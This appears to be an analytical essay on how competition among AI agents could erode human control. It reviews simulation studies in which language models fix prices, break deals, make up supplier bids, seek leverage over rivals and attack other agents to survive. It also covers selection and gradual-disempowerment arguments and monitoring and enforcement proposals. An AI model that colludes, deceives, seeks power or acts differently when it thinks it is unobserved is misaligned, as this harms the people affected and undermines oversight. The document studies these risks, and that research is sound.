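In a contest reported in August 2026, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. (The blogger Manton Reece quotes this from TechCrunch in a July 2026 post.)

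Suppose three vending machines all charge $2.15 and split 300 customers evenly, each making a profit of $65. If one machine cuts its price by a cent and attracts all 300 customers, it makes $192. The other two can cut their prices in response, but only after they notice. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids during the test and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

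Other models have had more success with cartels. Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* report. Opus 4.6 also raised its own Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short of them. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used private messages to agree on minimum prices in auctions with three buyers and three sellers.

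Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Besides bringing in money, as a cartel does, this plan would have let Fable 5 dictate the competitor's prices, which makes it one of the clearest examples of a current model seeking power over a rival.

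Counting cartels can't show whether Fable 5 would have behaved better alone, because a cartel needs at least two sellers. A better comparison would give the same model the same instructions in both versions of Vending-Bench and measure an offence that is possible in both, such as lying to suppliers. Both of the contests just described had three competitors, so they also don't show how behaviour changes with the number of competitors.

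### Changing the number of sellers

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, just by watching each other's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion (*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, 2026). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested whether tacit collusion persists when there are more sellers or when the sellers differ.

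Copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to supply, and the agents could see one another's past prices but not the formula for demand. With two sellers, the Nash equilibrium price for a single round is $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. Pairs instructed to value only the current round's profit charged about $1.47, while pairs instructed to value future profits highly charged $1.80. The theory of repeated games predicts this pattern.

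Keppo and colleagues then added more patient sellers, with ten runs for each number. They compared every result with $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more:

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Above that price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
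| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | never |

By the corrected measure, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. The figure for five sellers is also too low to compare directly with the rest, because it is the lowest price in the final round, not an average across sellers. Collusion can also be measured by how far prices rise from the competitive level towards the monopoly level, which also depends on the number of sellers. Two sellers raised prices 73% of the way, three all the way, four 42% and five at least 26%. Having more rivals eventually made collusion harder, but adding a third seller strengthened it, and even five sellers kept prices above the competitive level.

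Differences between two sellers weakened collusion in some cases. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one seller was patient and the other was not, and 7% above it when only one could see the other's past prices. But pairing the model with a version less than half its size hardly lowered the price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the sellers' strength, but both sellers had the same costs and equally attractive products, so neither had more market power.

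The agents may not have calculated their prices carefully. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, patient pairs charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Both agents would have earned more by charging less. Short-sighted pairs charged about $1.05, although either agent could have earned more by raising its price alone. GPT-5-mini seems to have associated patience with high prices and impatience with low ones, without working out how high or low to set them.

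### Sharing or killing when energy runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world where agents need energy to live. An agent can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but gives the agent no goal.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Doing nothing uses one unit per step, so killing the other agent roughly doubles the time an agent has left. In a separate test, agents had to fetch a treasure, but the only way to it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly. These are the results for six of the eight models:

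| Model | Attacked | Attacked if the prompt called it a game | Shared energy | Crossed the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |

(The sharing rates are from the version that did not mention a game.)

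Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as evidence of a survival instinct. But the models that killed to survive did not consistently avoid the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually refused to cross. A single drive to survive would not produce this pattern. Gemini's choices are consistent with survival being an instrumental goal, which it gave up when a task required it, but they could also come from a habit of following instructions.

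All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% is a change from five attacks to one, and even a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

The results also don't show whether agents become more violent when they have more rivals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked in a larger simulation with up to 60 agents too, but that simulation also had a regular supply of energy. In the two-agent test, both agents always started with the same amount of energy.

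### Instructions, suspicion and imitation

Much of the competition that researchers observe can come from the agent's instructions. Radio Royal notes that Claude Opus 4.6's instructions in Vending-Bench were to do whatever it took to make money. Small differences in wording matter too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a standard pricing test with two prompts, one that warns against undermining profits and one that points out that a lower price sells more. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calls its own versions of these prompts "collusive" and "competitive", although neither label appears to be part of the instructions. An earlier comparison found that wording changed how far prices rose, but prices stayed above the competitive level either way, according to Keppo and colleagues.

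A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that models seek money or power for their own reasons, and better evidence of how an agent would behave if a business told it only to maximise profit.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which could make them look better or worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs post, suggests that a model can excuse bad behaviour if it thinks no real people are affected. But Opus 4.8 also turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules", apparently to avoid a penalty in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds. A model that refuses only to avoid a penalty might join the cartel if it thought nobody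 was checking.

In the office tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 trials in which an agent clearly said it suspected a test, and in ten of these it did not take the shortcut. They could not detect suspicions that agents didn't express. In the survival tests, telling agents that they were in a game never made them attack more, and it may have made two of the models attack less. This is some evidence against the idea that models are more violent when they think nothing is real, but six trials per model are too few to be sure.

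Imitation is the hardest of the three to rule out. Masumori and Ikegami think their agents learned to value survival from human writing, which is full of characters who value it. Models' training data also includes accounts of price wars and the Cold War. Payne replies that if his models had simply copied Cold War history, they would have behaved alike, and more cautiously. Their different behavior shows that this history did not lead to a single outcome, but two models could still be imitating different stories or different leaders.

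A more informative test would change the payoffs but keep the story. If killing a neighbour used more energy than it gained, an agent trying to live longer would stop attacking, while one acting out a survival story might continue. The office tasks make this kind of comparison between useful and useless shortcuts, and the results suggest that models do respond to incentives when the story is mundane enough.

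### How to test the effect of rivals directly

Only the pricing study by Keppo and colleagues varied the number of rivals while keeping the agents and their instructions the same, and it measured prices, not attempts to take control. None of these experiments varied only how evenly the competitors shared power.

A better experiment could build on the office tasks. Suppose ten teams each have an account with 100 cloud credits and a target that takes most of those credits to meet. An AI agent runs the first team. It can do its work, trade credits, make agreements, take another team's credits, or seize an administrator's account that controls all the other accounts. Taking one team's credits would count as acquiring resources, and seizing the administrator's account would count as an attempt at total control.

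The researchers would vary the number of rivals by changing how many of the other nine accounts belong to AI agents that can notice a theft and respond. Simple programs that never respond would hold the rest. With no AI agents among the nine, the first agent would be in the position of a singleton. The number of accounts, the credits in each and the first agent's instructions would stay the same, so adding rivals would not make credits scarcer. The first agent would have to know which accounts could respond.

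A second experiment would keep the number of AI agents at five and change how they share power. Each would have a certain strength, which sets its chance of winning a dispute over credits, and rivals could combine their strengths:

| Version | Strength of the agent under study | Strength of each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | 20 | 20 |
| Leader | 40 | 15 |
| Near-singleton | 96 | 1 |
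| Underdog | 4 | 24 |

The other four agents can defeat the leader if they act together, but they have almost no chance against the near-singleton. Comparing the two versions would show whether the threat of an alliance restrains a strong agent. Agents should be able to make binding agreements in some runs but not in others, because much of the theory depends on whether promises are credible.

The instructions should give each agent its target without mentioning winning or competitors, and agents should learn about their rivals from the directory of accounts. In some runs, stolen credits should be useless, to test whether agents take credits because they are useful. Other runs should replace cloud credits with something like library storage space, because training data may contain fewer stories about people fighting over it.

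The experiment would need many more runs than most of these studies had. If agents try to take control in 5% of runs in one version and 10% in another, researchers need about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Agents in the same run influence each other, so each run counts as one observation, however many agents are in it. The four versions in the table would take about 1,740 runs, close to the number of trials in *Instrumental Choices*.

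Researchers should report how often each agent tries to take control and the share of runs in which at least one agent does, because adding agents can raise that share even if none becomes more aggressive. They should also record when each attempt happens, since an agent that treats its rivals as a threat might be no more likely to try than a singleton, but might try much sooner.

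## Can competition remove human control without any AI seeking power?

If some AIs gain resources faster than others, for whatever reason, they will end up with most of the resources even if none of them wants power. An experiment could therefore find no attempts to take control while people are steadily losing it. This process is selection, which determines which agents remain after a long period of competition and how much they control. It differs from instrumental convergence, which is about what agents have reason to do.

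### Gaining power without choosing it

A chess robot that seeks power buys computers because it expects them to help it win, and it would stop if it learned that they didn't help. Now consider two kinds of trading program that do no such reasoning. One kind reinvests 10% of its resources every year and the other reinvests 5%, simply because their developers chose those figures. Suppose each kind's resources grow at the rate it reinvests. If the faster kind starts with a share s of all resources, its share after t years is

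s × 1.10^t / (s × 1.10^t + (1 − s) × 1.05^t).

| Years | Share of the faster kind if it starts with 50% | Share if it starts with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 76% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 91% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |

If the two kinds start with equal resources, the faster kind has 91% of the total after 50 years. Neither program has changed in that time, and neither has a desire for power.

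The slower kind is still more than eleven times as rich as when it started. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses in which an agent can lose to competitors. It may run out of resources and die, or it may survive with an ever-smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom doubts that agents in the second position could hold off their competitors forever.

### What competition could wear away

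Bostrom's examples involve uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. An upload could hire a specialised module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make decisions about its personal life. Uploads that kept doing these things themselves might enjoy it, but they would be less efficient and would fall behind the others. The economy might eventually be rich and complex but have nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because humour, friendship and games no longer help them compete.

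Copying could quickly make the competition severe. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about one two-thousandth of its starting level within a year.

Some apparently useless traits and behaviours survive competition. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to support it, and dancing or poetry might similarly advertise an upload's abilities. Bostrom replies that uploads may not need to attract mates, and that they could prove their abilities using fewer resources by hiring an auditor.

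He argues only that we have no strong reason to expect evolution to go better, and doesn't predict that any of this will happen. The scenario requires that nobody limits copying or outsourcing, but it doesn't require a failure of alignment, because his uploads start out with human values. He thinks that if competition leads to this outcome by default, only a singleton could prevent it.

### Natural selection among AIs

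Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a similar process will shape AIs. He uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies to AI:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. Companies will give their agents different goals and limits, developers will build new systems from the code, data and methods of old ones, and people will make more copies of the systems that work best. He calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. The lancet liver fluke, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, but the fluke has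 no plan to harm the ant.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better. Its owner then expands, and competitors copy the agent. Selection could shift power to such agents even if none of them wants it. Hendrycks thinks selection would also favour AIs that want power, deceive people or resist being switched off.

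Hendrycks accepts that some developers may build AIs that care about people, but he expects less scrupulous AIs to outcompete them. He also accepts that global coordination could stop this process, although the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

### The production web

Humans can also lose control through a series of ordinary business decisions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without records they can follow.

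Meanwhile, people receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch also gives a version in which companies automate engineers before managers and another in which the banks automate themselves and keep up, and both end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because slower producers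 lose business whichever jobs the others automate first.

Some of Critch's stories do involve power-seeking. In a faster version, automated organisations leak information to weaken companies' bargaining positions, and armed drones visit heads of state who are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons. His "flash war" is a clearer example of humans losing control without AI power-seeking, because neither of the systems involved is trying to gain anything. Two countries set up automatic systems to answer any attack with total retaliation, and one system malfunctions.

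It is also doubtful whether the AIs in the production web are aligned. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices. An AI manager aligned with its shareholders could produce just as much and spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, presumably including drinking water. For the story to work with nearly aligned AIs, the companies' boards have to give up control themselves. Each board might prefer that all boards review their AI's decisions, but find that reviews make its own company too slow to compete. This is a prisoner's dilemma among the boards, and an AI that obeys its own board doesn't solve it.

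Critch therefore recommends giving every AI strong preferences against pushing people aside. He also recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more. He considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary.

### Economies and states that no longer need people

The companies Critch describes stop serving people once they no longer need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that people influence these systems deliberately through voting, strikes and boycotts, but also in a way that is easier to overlook because nobody intends it. The systems have always depended on human work and thought, so they have had to provide for people reasonably well.

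In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people as both workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do. If AIs take over all these roles, the limits disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so strong institutions can outlast a state's need for its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still needed people to staff its government and army, and a fully automated state would not.

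Competition could have a milder or a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

When one institution tries to correct a problem in another, it can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then eat, but they depend on the state, which no longer needs them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

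In this account, aligning each AI with its user is not enough. Every AI may follow its instructions, but the companies and governments giving those instructions have their own incentives to replace people. Coordination fails because a country that holds back risks falling behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair for the early stages, when people could still interrupt progress by voting or striking, but it matters less later because a strike has little effect on an employer that no longer needs workers.

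### How strong would the selection be?

Hendrycks says that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions are met, so the only open question is how intense it is. The intensity makes a large difference to the outcome. Suppose an AI that looks after people grows by 9.9% a year and a ruthless competitor grows by 10%. If they start out equal, the caring AI still has 49% of their combined resources after 50 years. If caring for people cuts its growth to 5%, it has only 9%.

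Feeding and housing people might use only a tiny fraction of a very rich economy's output. Waiting for their approval could be a much larger competitive handicap, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. Better alignment would reduce this handicap, because an AI that could reliably predict what people wanted would need to wait for approval less often.

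Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. If most of the world's agents are copies of a few models, they may not differ much, and developers can train an unwanted trait out of a new model. Hendrycks replies that users will customise their agents and that AIs can imitate successful behaviour. Even if the AIs were identical, the companies that run them would still differ, and competition could favour companies that give their AIs fewer limits.

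Owners also choose which systems to copy. Dog breeders have used this control to make dogs friendlier than wolves, so selection need not favour selfishness. But owners can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during tests. Suppose a company copies its agents in proportion to their profits, and agents that cheat earn 10% more than honest ones. The cheats will spread unless audits remove at least about 9% of them in every round.

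Aligned AIs could also help people coordinate. Fairly few governments and companies control the most advanced AI, and none of them would want a race that ended in their own deaths. Aligned advisers could warn them where the race was heading, suggest a deal and help verify it. This makes a sudden catastrophe much less likely if everyone could foresee it. It helps less with a gradual loss of influence, since each step may look profitable and the harm may appear long after the loss has become hard to reverse.

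### Rules for many AIs

If the danger comes from how AIs interact, making each one safe separately may not be enough. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed an agenda, distributional AGI safety, for the possibility that general intelligence will arise from many specialised agents working together. *Institutional AI*, which builds on this agenda, warns that agents that seem aligned when tested alone can still end up colluding when they interact.

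It proposes a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. Monitors would watch the agents while they work and apply rewards and sanctions. This is meant to make following the rules an agent's best choice even if training failed to give it good goals.

Whether this works depends on how much the monitors see and what they can take away. If an agent gains 10 by colluding and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to be above 40 to deter it. An agent that owns only 30 can't pay that, so the monitors would need another sanction, such as shutting it down. They would also need the ability to impose it on an agent that resists.

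Property rights would give AI agents something to lose, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein favour them. But these rights would also let AIs decide how much to reinvest and whether to copy themselves, so human owners would have less control over selection. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, partly to preserve people's influence over which AIs spread. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AIs can own, as well as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it.

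For enforcement, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that join forces, with human help, against any AI that tries to dominate the rest. He compares it to human groups, which have often united against would-be tyrants. It works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, and the group might collude against people. Hendrycks therefore wants the AIs to remain dependent on people, but he admits that people would have little to offer advanced AIs and that competition would create pressure to remove any dependence people built in.

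### Would the enforcer be a singleton?

In the example of the two trading programs, an enforcer could stop the faster kind from gaining ground by taking about 4.5% of its resources every year. To do this worldwide, the enforcer would need the power to tax the strongest agent even if that agent refused, and to stop any group from overthrowing the enforcer. These are nearly the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. An enforcer that had both at the highest level would be a singleton, even if it did nothing else. Bostrom allows for a very limited singleton, such as a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice in daily life.

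A treaty that its strongest members could leave would not be a singleton, but it might still be enough if the others had time to respond. Suppose four equally strong powers agree to grow by only 5% a year, and one of them leaves and grows by 10%. It would take almost 24 years to become stronger than the other three combined, so they could impose sanctions or abandon the limit long before then. If it doubled its resources every year instead, they would have only about 20 months. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore more convincing when growth is fast or cheating is hard to detect.

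A singleton that ended the race could also introduce a worse problem. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do these things, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. People would still have to get the enforcer's goals or rules right before it became too strong to correct.

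Ownership also differs between the two worlds. Among many comparable agents, shares and land remain valuable as long as those who could seize them prefer to respect the law. Even then, owners may lose influence if others grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Under a singleton, people own only what its goals or rules allow them to keep, so even shares in the company that built it could be worthless the day after it took control.
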